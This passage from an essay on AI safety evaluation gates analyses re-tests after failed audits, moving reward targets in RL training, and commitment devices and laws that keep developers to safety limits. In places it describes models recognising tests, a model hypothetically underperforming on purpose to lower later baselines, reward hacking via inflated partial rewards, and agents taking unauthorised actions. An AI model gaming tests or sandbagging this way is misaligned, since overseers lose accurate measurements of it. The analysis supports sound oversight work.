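The method works best for common faults. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations, and if a dangerous action occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of that size has an 88% chance of containing no example. A developer would still need artificial tests for rare and severe harms, which are the tests that models recognise most easily.

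### When refusing a re-test does harm

A rule against all re-tests would also lead to mistakes. The 1.5% model fails its first audit about 8% of the time, and a model at exactly 2% fails 44% of the time. The rule would be hardest on the developers that test the most. Suppose a careful developer has five gates for different kinds of harm, and its model is at 1.5% on each. If the results are independent, the model has a 35% chance of failing at least one gate and never being released. With a single gate, the chance would be only 8%. Companies would soon run fewer official tests, or try them privately first.

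The rule would also keep repaired models off the market. OpenAI plans to train the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra further, which would be pointless if one failure ruled out every later version. If Hsu and Arnesen are right about their six models, some failures come from a confusing test, and in those cases the developer should fix the test and run it again.

Developers could misuse the argument that a test was unrealistic, because they can make it about any result they dislike. Passes are open to the same doubt, since Anthropic has warned that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). A developer that replaces a test it considers unrealistic should therefore rescore its earlier models with the new one, as it would after repairing a faulty grader.

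One re-test on new tasks is usually enough for a model that failed by bad luck. Before running more re-tests, the developer should have to name the fault it has fixed and predict which failures will disappear.

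## Reward targets that move during training

Retesting a model doesn't change it unless the developer trains it between tests, but moving a reward target does, and the new behaviour is present at every later gate. Developers routinely move reward targets, usually without lowering any standard. A move lowers the standard when it changes which answers receive the highest reward.

### Comparing a reward with an average

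Reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded answers more likely, but a reward of 0.3 means little by itself. Training therefore usually compares each reward with a *baseline*, such as the moving average of recent rewards. The reward minus the baseline is the answer's *advantage*. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

This baseline follows past results, like the target of Weitzman's manager, but it doesn't change which way of answering is best. For two ways of answering, A and B, and a baseline b:

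average of (A's reward − b) = A's average reward − b

average of (B's reward − b) = B's average reward − b

Subtracting the same baseline from two average rewards doesn't change which is higher. The baseline drops when a model does badly, but a perfect answer still gets a higher reward than a poor one. A model that understood its training and cared about later rewards might in principle deliberately do worse to keep later baselines low.

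### Comparing answers with each other

Many developers use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to the DeepSeekMath project. The model answers the same question several times, and the group's own average is the baseline:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

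Suppose four answers receive rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and an acceptable answer needs 0.8. The average is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.0866, so the last answer has an advantage of (0.3 − 0.15)/0.0866, or about 1.73, and the others have about −0.58. Training makes the last answer more likely even though all four fail.

This is a sensible way to learn, since 0.3 is better than 0.1. *What Broke & Why* (2026) adds that the comparison is fair because all the answers in the group are to the same question. But rewards of 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9 would give the same four advantages, and in that group the last answer is acceptable. An advantage of 1.73 therefore does not show whether an answer meets the requirement, and a developer should never use it as a pass/fail test.

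Rewarding the best of several failures can still teach a model bad habits if the grader's partial scores are misleading. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge which of two solutions was correct. Wrong judgements earned −1 or −2. In one group the average reward was −1.125, so a wrong judgement that earned −1 had an advantage of +0.125. In one early training batch, 18% of all answers were failures with a positive advantage.

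Their remedy is to set a floor under the baseline at the pass mark, so that the baseline follows the group average only when that average is higher. With a floor of 0.8 in the earlier example, and without dividing by the standard deviation, the four advantages become −0.7, −0.7, −0.7 and −0.5. Training then discourages all four answers, but it discourages the best one least.

| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary GRPO | With the floor |
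|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Code | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Code | 47.0% | 47.2% |

Garg and colleagues emphasise the gains on the unfamiliar subject, but one gain is only 0.2 points, and the floor lowered performance by about 1.5 points on the subject the model had trained on. Encouraging some failed answers early on evidently did little lasting damage here, probably because correct judgements always received more reward than wrong ones.

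*RMSWeb* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, uses relative scores only when the best answer in a group is good enough, and handles the other groups separately. It also avoids giving credit for superficial similarity, because a web address that is nearly right may lead to the wrong date.

### Lowering the pass mark

Now suppose the reward is 1 for an answer that scores at least 0.8 and 0 for anything else. Every answer fails, so the team lowers the threshold to 0.3. An answer that scores 0.3 now gets the same reward as one that scores 0.95. Once all the answers in a group pass, they all get a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and GRPO gets no training signal from that question. The model can therefore stop improving once its answers score 0.3.

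In the opening section's example, a team lowers the number of tests a coding model must pass to earn its reward from ten to eight. If the two hardest tests check that the model's program refuses a wrong password, a program that lets everybody in can now earn full reward. If the team instead gave a tenth of a point for each test passed, that program would still earn some reward, but less than one that passed all ten.

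Restoring the original target later may not repair the damage. If the model has learned to write only programs that let everybody in, they will all fail again, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every answer fails, just as it gets none when every answer passes.

### A limit enforced by a rising penalty

Safety training can also include a limit on harm. In the *Lagrangian method*, the model loses reward for harmful behaviour, and the penalty grows for as long as the harm exceeds the limit:

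- reward used in training = task reward − penalty × cost
- next penalty = this penalty + step size × (measured cost − limit), but never below zero

Suppose an agent averages 3.1 unauthorised actions per batch of 100 tasks, the limit is 2, and the step size is 0.1. The penalty rises by 0.1 × (3.1 − 2) = 0.11 per step. If the penalty starts at zero and the agent doesn't improve, it reaches 1.1 after ten steps. An unauthorised action that gains the agent one extra point of reward then lowers its net reward.

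If the developer resets the limit to 3.1 after five steps, the difference is zero and the penalty stays at 0.55, so that action is still worth taking. If the agent later lowers its cost to 2.5, the penalty falls by 0.06 per step because the cost is below the new limit, and training lets the agent get worse again. A limit that followed the moving average of the cost would be even weaker, because the difference would always be close to zero and the penalty would hardly rise whatever the agent did.

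*Safe RLHF* (2023) brought this method to language models, using one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later variant that requires high confidence that harm stays within the limit, not just an acceptable average. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and weighs reward against harm as the model answers, so a developer who loosened the limit could tighten it again without retraining.

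The most useful recent evidence is Han's *Safety as a Budget* (2026), which trained a small model that answers questions about images and set a limit on how often it gave harmful help. The limit did not change during a run.

| Limit on harmful help during training | Harmful answers in a separate test |
|---|---|
| None | 12.2% |
| 20% | 12.0% |
| 10% | 7.6% |
| 5% | 6.5% |

The 20% limit had almost no effect, because the model soon met it and the penalty returned to zero. The 5% limit was still reducing harm when training ended.

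How far the penalty rises also seems to matter. Han repeated the 10% run with different random starts. Harm fell by 0.2 points in the run where the penalty averaged 1.33, by 4.6 points where it averaged 1.60, and by 5.7 points where it averaged 2.36. These results suggest that a reset that stops the penalty from rising early on could lose most of the benefit, though three runs can't establish a pattern.

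No published experiment seems to have raised a limit during training because the model had missed it, then compared the result with a model trained under the original limit. There also seems to be no such test for a lowered pass mark. Han's runs show the effect of looser limits applied from the start, so they are only indirect evidence about resets.

### When the limit stays but the measurement is wrong

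A limit can also fail without anyone changing it. When Han altered the scores to understate harm, the model appeared to meet the 10% limit and the penalty fell to zero. Harmful answers averaged 12.2% over three runs, compared with 7.5% with the original scores.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, can also cancel the penalty. If the answers differ only in how harmful they are, a larger penalty increases the gaps between their rewards and the standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantages don't change. In three of Han's runs, the penalty rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but the model gave harmful answers 10.2% of the time, compared with 8.9% without a limit. *SafeDojo* (2026), which applies this kind of training to robots, avoids the problem by standardising the task reward and the safety cost separately. Han reduced harmful answers to 4.8% with a similar change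 and corrected scores.

Another of Han's experiments compares loosening a limit with correcting its measurement. The model had a limit on harm and a 10% limit on refusing harmless requests. The scorer measured a refusal rate of 18% when the true rate was about 2%, so the penalty for refusing kept rising and discouraged the model from refusing harmful requests too. Harm was 12.7%, barely below the 13.3% without limits.

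Raising the refusal limit to 26% reduced harm to 9.5%, and correcting the scores reduced it to 7.1%. Part of this difference arose because Han also corrected the harm scores; correcting only the refusal scores reduced harm to 8.1%. The 26% limit was the old limit plus the scorer's error of 16 points. It achieved more than half of the improvement that correction did, and the model still refused only 3% of harmless requests in the test. A developer that knows the size of a measurement error can reasonably allow for it in the limit, although correcting the measurement worked better here.

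### Starting easy and returning to the full mark

Temporarily lowering a reward target can give a model that fails every attempt a way to start learning. The best case for doing this comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They used three kinds of reward to train a model on a family of programming puzzles in an invented language, which it had failed to solve even in 128 attempts.

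| What earned the reward | Programs that passed every test |
|---|---|
| Passing every test, throughout | Training stalled near zero |
| The share of tests passed, throughout | Less than 0.01% |
| The share of tests passed, then passing every test | Nearly 100% |

Training had to start with partial credit because the model would have learned nothing if it had been held to the strict mark from the beginning. The strict mark was still needed later, since a model trained only on partial credit would almost never have written a correct program.

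The return to the strict mark also took patience. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test, and then the success rate jumped. A team that checked after 200 steps might have decided that the strict mark was unrealistic and lowered it again. Deciding in advance how long to wait after the switch would help.

Partial credit didn't always work. On a harder family of puzzles, the share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and no program ever passed every test. Planning to restore the full target therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will reach it, and the team must be prepared for it to fail.

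A team can also make the tasks easier without changing the pass mark. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, asked a small model to find a path through a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten points each. The model never succeeded, so it never earned a reward. Ordinary training failed, as did three methods meant for rare rewards, including one that gave credit for intermediate steps. Training worked when they mixed in an equal number of networks with five branches of five points each and kept the same pass-or-fail reward.

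Not every easy task helped. When training included two-branch networks, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering, which doesn't work on networks with ten. Its average reward rose to about 0.5 and levelled off, which would have looked like progress to anyone who checked only the average, but the model was solving the easy half of the tasks and none of the hard half.

Such a sequence of tasks is a *curriculum*. *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025) describes one that uses the model's recent rewards to set the difficulty of the next problems. This is a form of target ratcheting, but a model that struggles gets easier problems rather than credit for wrong answers.

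Making problems somewhat harder during training may work better than keeping them at a comfortable difficulty. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, trained models on school mathematics problems chosen by how often the current model solved them. Models that stayed with medium problems got 64.5% of the final test right. Moving on to somewhat harder problems raised this to 65.9%, but moving on to even harder ones lowered it to 64.1%. The differences are small and come from three runs each, but they are easy to interpret because every model took the same final test.

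### Dropping the problems that a model can't solve

A group of answers that all fail gives GRPO no training signal, so developers often drop problems that produce such groups. Han kept only 130 of 598 harmful requests, those on which four attempts gave mixed results. Filtering saves computing time and needn't lower the standard, provided the final test isn't filtered in the same way. Han's test used more than 1,000 prompts that were not selected by how difficult they were for the model.

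Changing a reward target after it is missed risks giving up on a problem too soon. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) reports that hard problems often stay unsolved for many steps and then abruptly become solvable. The reward stays at zero until then, so it can't show which problems are close to that point. In the paper's puzzle experiment, a rule that dropped problems after 300 steps without much success would have removed the ones the model later mastered.

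*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that GRPO also gives too little credit for rare successes. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time, and one answer in a group of four is right. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so that answer's advantage is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 before it is divided by the standard deviation. Subtracting the model's true success rate instead would give 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

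*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes keeping the unsolved problems and replacing the group average with a fixed standard. Every right answer gets +1 and every wrong one −1, so the model can still learn when all its answers are wrong. But learning mainly from failure can make training unstable. In another method that Prakash and Buvanesh tried, heavy penalties on wrong answers made the model repeat the same characters.

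Dropping unsolved problems from the final score is a reset because it changes the scope of the test. If a model solves 60 problems out of 100 and the developer removes 20 of the 40 it failed, its score rises from 60% to 75% without the model learning anything.

### Replacing a bad reward

Sometimes the reward itself is flawed. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studied rewards written by language models for simple maze tasks. One common mistake was rewarding intermediate steps too much, for example by giving 0.02 points for every move forward. If finishing the maze earned 1 point, an agent could get more points by moving forward 60 times than by finishing. Such an agent collects high rewards but seldom succeeds.

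The remedy was to show the language model this pattern and have it rewrite the reward. On two of the mazes, agents trained with the rewritten rewards reached 80% success in fewer attempts than agents trained with human-written rewards, not counting the attempts spent on the rewriting. The measure of success stayed the same when the failure led to a new reward, so the experiment could show whether the new reward was better.

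Lowering the pass mark can also produce high rewards with little success. Before keeping any new reward target, a developer should therefore score the model's answers against the old one too.

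## Commitment devices and rules for revising a standard

Scoring a model against both the old and new targets shows a team what a reset changed, but the team can still ignore the old score. A *commitment device* is an arrangement that makes it hard or impossible to abandon an earlier decision. A developer could use one to hold itself to a safety limit, as long as it can still correct a limit that turns out to be wrong.

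### A promise that stops being worth keeping

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes *time inconsistency*, in which a plan that is best when made is no longer preferred when the time comes to carry it out. In one example, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, because then it won't have to pay for dams, so it announces that it won't build dams there. But once houses exist, protecting them is worth the money, and people who foresee this build there despite the announcement.

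The same thing can happen to a deployment gate. In an invented example, a developer sets its limit in January and audits the model in June. The possible results are worth these amounts to the developer:

| Result in June | Value |
|---|---|
| The model passes and goes out | $100 million |
| The model fails and goes out anyway | $70 million |
| The model fails and the developer holds it until it is fixed | $50 million |

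Before the audit, the team can do extra safety work that costs the developer $5 million and cuts the chance of failure from 60% to 10%. The work is tedious and management can't easily check it, so the team does it only if a failure would hold up the model. In January, the two policies are worth

- hold any failing model: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 − 5 = $90 million
- release it anyway: 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 70 = $82 million

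so the developer prefers to hold. In June, with a failed model in front of it, the developer compares $70 million with $50 million and prefers to release. The safety work is in the past by then, and holding the model can't change whether the team did it. A team that sees this coming skips the work, and the developer ends up with the $82 million policy.

The developer would do best by making the promise, having the team believe it, and then breaking it. This is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 70 − 5 = $92 million, but the developer can probably do it only once.

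Now suppose the developer must pay a penalty P if it releases a failing model. It will hold the model if 70 − P is less than 50, so P must be more than $20 million. If there is only a probability q that it will really have to pay, the condition becomes

P > 20/q.

If the chance is one in four, the penalty has to exceed $80 million. The developer may also be able to escape the penalty. If its board can withdraw a $100 million pledge and the resulting bad press costs it only $5 million, the penalty is effectively $5 million.

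Nobody knows in January how strong the temptation will be in June. If a competitor launches a similar product in May, holding the model might be worth only $10 million, and a $30 million penalty that looked large enough in January would then be too small.

These figures also include only the harm that the developer would bear. If releasing the failed model would cost other people $40 million, society would be better off if the developer withheld it, but the developer has no reason of its own to adopt a penalty that large, so someone else would have to impose it.

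### Trials with savers and smokers

Two randomised trials run with a bank in the Philippines show that commitment devices can work for people who choose them. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account that they couldn't withdraw from until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, yet 202 of them (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings among everyone who received the offer, including those who declined, had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group. The bank allowed early withdrawals for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, with documents as proof.

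In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers a contract under which they deposited their own money for six months and then took a urine test. They got the money back if they passed, and otherwise it went to charity. Only 11% accepted. Smokers who were offered the contract were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, and the effect persisted in surprise tests after a year. If the offer affected only the people who accepted it, it raised their chance of quitting by about 27 percentage points. Even so, about two thirds of those who signed the contract failed.

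In another trial in the Philippines, described in *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2020), savers chose their own penalty for missing a regular deposit, and 55% of them defaulted. The best explanation was that they had chosen penalties too small to change their behaviour. AI developers that design their own penalties could also set them too low, either because they underestimate the pressure they will be under or because a small penalty gets them most of the good publicity.

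The smoking contract had two features that most AI safety promises lack: the bank held the money, and someone other than the smoker judged the test result. Its low take-up is also a concern for voluntary schemes, because the developers who most need a commitment device may be the least likely to adopt one. The comparison is limited, however, because a smoker struggles with a personal habit, whereas a developer faces pressure from competitors and investors, and its managers may change.

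### How the EU's deficit limit bent

The European Union's Stability and Growth Pact limited government deficits to 3% of GDP, with fines for euro members that repeatedly broke the limit. Germany had pressed hardest for the pact in the 1990s, but from 2002 both Germany and France exceeded the limit. In November 2003, the European Commission recommended moving both countries a step closer to fines. The finance ministers fell short of the majority needed to approve this and put the procedures on hold. Each country could vote on the other's case, though not on its own.

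The Commission took the ministers to the European Court of Justice, which in July 2004 annulled their decision to suspend the procedures but did not make them vote for the next step. In 2005 the governments rewrote the rules, keeping the 3% limit but widening the exceptions. A country could previously claim a severe recession only if its economy had shrunk substantially, normally by at least 2% in a year. Under the new rules any fall in GDP could count, as could a long period of very low growth, and governments could get more time to correct a deficit.

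The fine could reach 0.5% of GDP a year, about €11 billion for Germany. But only ministers could impose it, and they might need leniency themselves, so q was close to zero and the size of P hardly mattered.

This was a reset, since the governments changed the rule after two large members missed it and the change helped those members. There were also good arguments for it. Economists had criticised the pact before 2003 for forcing countries to cut spending in a slump, and that criticism applied regardless of who had broken the limit. Both countries' deficits were back under 3% within a few years, so the looser rules did not lead to an immediate loss of fiscal discipline. The reform would have been easier to trust if the governments had finished the German and French cases under the old rules before adopting new ones.

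### Making an exception expensive

A rule that nobody can break would be a mistake if circumstances can change unpredictably. Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, studied a government that hands control of inflation to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. The government can overrule the banker, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. Lohmann found that the best penalty is above zero, since the promise would otherwise be worthless, but low enough that the government can still act. In ordinary times the banker decides freely. After a large enough shock, the banker gives in to the government just enough to avoid being overruled, so the right to overrule can influence policy even if the government never uses it.

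In the example, the developer usually gains $20 million by releasing a failing model instead of holding it. Suppose that in one case out of 20, an emergency makes release worth $200 million more than holding, perhaps because the agent can repair a flaw that criminals are already exploiting. Under an unbreakable rule, the developer gives up that $200 million, or $10 million per failing model on average. With a $50 million penalty instead, the developer holds the model in the 19 ordinary cases and releases it in the emergency. It keeps $150 million after paying the penalty, or $7.5 million per failing model on average, and whoever receives the penalty gets the other $50 million.

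The advantage of this arrangement is that nobody has to decide what counts as an emergency, because the developer can release whenever it is willing to pay the penalty. But the developer may be willing to pay for purely commercial reasons. If a competitor's launch made delay $60 million more expensive, a $50 million penalty would be worth paying. An escape clause for a safety gate therefore needs both a penalty and a condition, such as an outside body's agreement that waiting would do more harm than release. METR's proposed clause set preconditions and required an embarrassing admission, which would act somewhat like a penalty.

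### What developers can do themselves

The devices differ most in who can undo them.

| Device | What it prevents | Who can undo it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions that apply only to later models | Rescue of the model that failed | The developer | Delay for models that a faulty test failed |
| Approval by a separate body | Loosening by managers who want the release | Whoever controls the body's membership and powers | Slower corrections |
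| Marked-up revisions | Edits that nobody notices | The developer | Very little |
| Legal duty to explain changes | Unexplained changes to the frameworks the law covers | Legislators and courts | Some paperwork, and perhaps vaguer promises |
| Outside audits | Lenient counting | Legislators, or the developer if the audit is voluntary | Money, time and access to secrets |
| Embedded evaluators | Changes that outsiders can't see | The developer, once the contract ends | Security risks and staff time |
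| Financial forfeits | Releases that gain less than the forfeit | Whoever holds the money | Some justified releases become too expensive |

Applying revisions only to later models removes the temptation to loosen a limit for the current model, but it doesn't remove the ratchet effect. Weitzman's formula assumes that a miss changes only later targets, and with the earlier numbers, the easier targets still offset 83% of the penalty. So a developer also needs a rule that a miss by itself is never a reason to change the limit.

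A separate body can enforce both rules if it has the power to refuse. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can therefore object to a looser threshold but can't formally block it. The powers it gained in April 2026 concern the company's Risk Reports and include approving the choice of outside reviewers. It also influences policy indirectly by electing some of the directors. According to Anthropic's 2023 description of the Trust, a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without its consent.

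OpenAI's arrangements focus more on decisions about models than on changes to the rules. A group of company leaders recommends safeguards, management accepts or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. In *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI also promised a framework with clear criteria for a successful launch, which the committee would approve. In the June example, the power to delay is more useful, because the committee could delay the release even if management had already raised the limit. To stop downward drift, however, a body also needs control of the limit for the next model.

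Marked-up copies of a revised policy take little work to produce, but they help readers least when the changes are largest. Anthropic links to marked-up copies of versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its policy, but not of version 3.0, the complete rewrite that dropped the implied promise to pause. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be mostly deletions and insertions. Readers would learn more from a list of the old commitments, each with its replacement or a note that it has none.

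A good explanation can also leave out a side effect. In July 2026 Anthropic again revised its threshold for automated research. It explained that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but overall progress was constant or slowing. This explanation is unusually clear because it gives a case that the new wording excludes. But the same threshold also determines when Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report, so the new wording exempts some cases from compulsory review. The changelog doesn't mention this. The exemption made little practical difference, because Anthropic has since declared the threshold met and the Trust can request a review in any case.

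### What the law requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53, imposes the most direct legal duty to explain a revision. The governor approved it in September 2025, and its main duties took effect in January 2026. Its rules on frameworks apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and, as Mayer Brown (2025) notes, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

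California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

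The law lets a developer loosen its framework, and it may even favour a reset over a waiver, although only a waiver keeps the original limit in place for the next model. If a developer releases its agent at 3.1% while its framework sets a limit of 2%, it has broken its framework and therefore the law, unless the framework allows exceptions. If it first raises the limit to 3.5% and publishes its reasons on time, it has complied.

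The 30 days also allow the developer to change the limit and release the model before it publishes the justification. It must still publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments on the day of release. But the law may not cover a gate for ordinary unauthorised actions if the developer doesn't treat it as part of managing catastrophic risk.

Another gap comes from companies keeping more than one framework. OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but its thresholds for High and Critical capability come from the separate Preparedness Framework. Anthropic similarly calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with SB 53 in a separate document. The duty to justify changes clearly covers a company's official framework, and it may cover changes to the other one, depending on how far the official framework relies on it. This may help explain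 Zhu's finding that developers were no more open about their changes after SB 53 took effect.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that the attorney general may impose civil penalties. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, one twentieth of what the hypothetical developer gains by releasing its failed model. The bad publicity from a violation could cost more than the fine.

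The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is stricter about changelogs. Companies that sign it agree to record how and why they changed their framework at every update, and to send the unredacted version to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The public may see only a summary. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a simple way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. Like SB 53, the code lets companies choose a looser limit if they can defend it.

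A federal law could still override state AI laws in the United States. No federal statute did so as of late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), although an executive order had directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would let stricter state laws survive, but has not released the full text. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that a Utah legislator at a December panel objected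 to a proposal to override state laws for three years, calling that period "a lifetime in AI".

The outcome matters for Illinois, where SB 315 provides for outside audits from 2028. An auditor who repeated the count would notice if a developer had left out 14 of its 31 unauthorised actions. Anthropic already promises an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its own procedures. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had published a new limit by its deadline without assessing whether the limit was any good.

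### Evaluators inside the company

*Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who work temporarily inside a company, with access to some of its systems and staff. They could discover changes that never appear in a published document. In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The largest team described so far has six people, who will spend four months at the company, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

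The evaluators have less access than Altman's promise suggested. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

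The larger problem for resets is that, as Mowshowitz points out, none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. If OpenAI raised an internal limit after a failed audit, they might never have a reason to look into it. Transluce and OpenAI hope to run a second assessment in early 2027 that would cover how test results inform release decisions, which is much closer to what is needed.

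Apollo did obtain the valuable right to explain publicly what limited its work. It can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. A developer could go further, with little downside, by letting embedded evaluators publish two numbers for each audit: the result and the limit in force when the audit began.

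OpenAI can also decline to renew the contracts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the accord is voluntary too.

### Putting money at stake

No leading AI developer seems to have agreed to forfeit money if it loosens a safety gate. A forfeit could work much like the smokers' deposits. The developer would deposit money with a trustee, an outside auditor would run the test, and the trustee would give the money away if the developer released a model that exceeded the original limit. The agreement would have to name that limit, or the developer could raise it first and keep the deposit. The developer would also lose less if the money went to a cause it would have supported anyway.

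The deposit would need to be very large. If a new model is expected to add $2 billion a year in profit, holding it back for three months costs about $500 million. A small company couldn't set aside that much, and a large company's directors would be reluctant to. A large forfeit also gives the developer more reason to dispute what counts as an unauthorised action.

A court can impose something similar afterwards. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from what he claims were risky practices. The suit relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied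 that he is singling it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. The case is undecided.

Taking away profits has the advantage that the penalty grows with the profit that tempts the developer to release. In the invented example, a court could take the whole $70 million the developer earns from the release. But the developer would still prefer to release unless it thought the chance of losing the money was at least about 29%. At that chance, it would expect to keep about $50 million on average, which is what it gets by holding the model.

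The attorney general also claims that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. Penalties for broken promises give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less. SB 53 limits how much less they can promise by listing ten subjects that a framework must cover, but it does not set how strict the framework must be on any of them.

### A procedure for the 2% gate

The following procedure combines several of these devices and applies them to the audit that found 31 unauthorised actions against a limit of 20.

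| Step | What the developer does | How it could game the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the rule | Keeps the limit, the grader and the definition of an unauthorised action as they were when training began | Loosen them just before training |
| 2. Record the miss | Logs 31 out of 1,000 on the day of the audit, with the number of earlier attempts | Run unofficial audits first and log only the last |
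| 3. Diagnose it | Looks for false flags among the 31 and missed actions among the other 969 | Check the 969 less carefully |
| 4. Decide on this model | Holds it, and allows a new audit under the limit of 20 after a documented repair | Call a trivial change a repair |
| 5. Propose any new limit | Bases it on evidence about harm, not on the score | Pay for several studies and submit the most helpful one |
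| 6. Get outside approval | Asks a body that gains nothing from the release and can refuse | Choose friendly members or rush the decision |
| 7. Publish the change | Releases the old text, the new text, the miss and the reasons before the new limit takes effect | Bury the change in a general rewrite |
| 8. Set an end date | Returns to 2% after a year unless the body approves the new limit again | Turn renewal into a routine |

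For the diagnosis, the developer can read a random sample of the 969 unflagged tasks instead of all of them. If the grader missed an unauthorised action in one in a hundred of them, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one such task. The people who read the logs should not know which tasks the grader flagged, so that they apply the same standard to both groups.

Suppose the team finds that 14 of the 31 flags were wrong. Under the procedure, the team may repair the grader but may not release the model on a corrected count of 17. Instead, it runs one new audit with the repaired grader, using 1,000 new tasks and the same limit of 20. If the model's true rate is 1.7%, it has about an 81% chance of passing. If the grader had also been missing actions and the true rate is 2.7%, the chance is only about 10%. The new audit takes some time, but nobody has to argue about whether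 the search for grading mistakes was fair.

A case for a new limit needs evidence about what unauthorised actions do. Suppose the developer originally decided that it could tolerate one serious loss per 20,000 tasks, and that past records showed one serious loss per 400 unauthorised actions. Those figures give the limit of 2%:

(1/20,000) ÷ (1/400) = 400/20,000 = 2%.

If better safeguards have since reduced serious losses to one per 700 unauthorised actions, the same reasoning gives a limit of 3.5%. Management wanted this limit a week after the audit, but it now has a justification that anyone can check without knowing the score of 31.

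The developer also needs enough evidence. Among 2,800 past unauthorised actions, the old rate predicts seven serious losses and the new rate predicts four. Finding only four would prove little, because a developer whose safeguards had not improved would see four or fewer about 17% of the time. Among 28,000 unauthorised actions, the predictions would be 70 and 40, and luck could not plausibly explain a count as low as 40. If 2% of tasks involve an unauthorised action, the developer would need records from about 1.4 million tasks, which is feasible for a widely used agent but not for a new one. The outside body should also see every study the developer commissioned, including any that supported a stricter limit.

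Step 4 has a real drawback if the new evidence is good, because the developer must withhold a model at 3.1% even though everyone now agrees that 3.5% is safe enough. Without this rule, however, every miss would give the developer a reason to seek a higher limit. If waiting would do serious harm, the developer can ask the outside body for a waiver, pay the agreed forfeit and announce that it is releasing a model that failed. The limit for the next model stays at 2% until the body approves a new limit.

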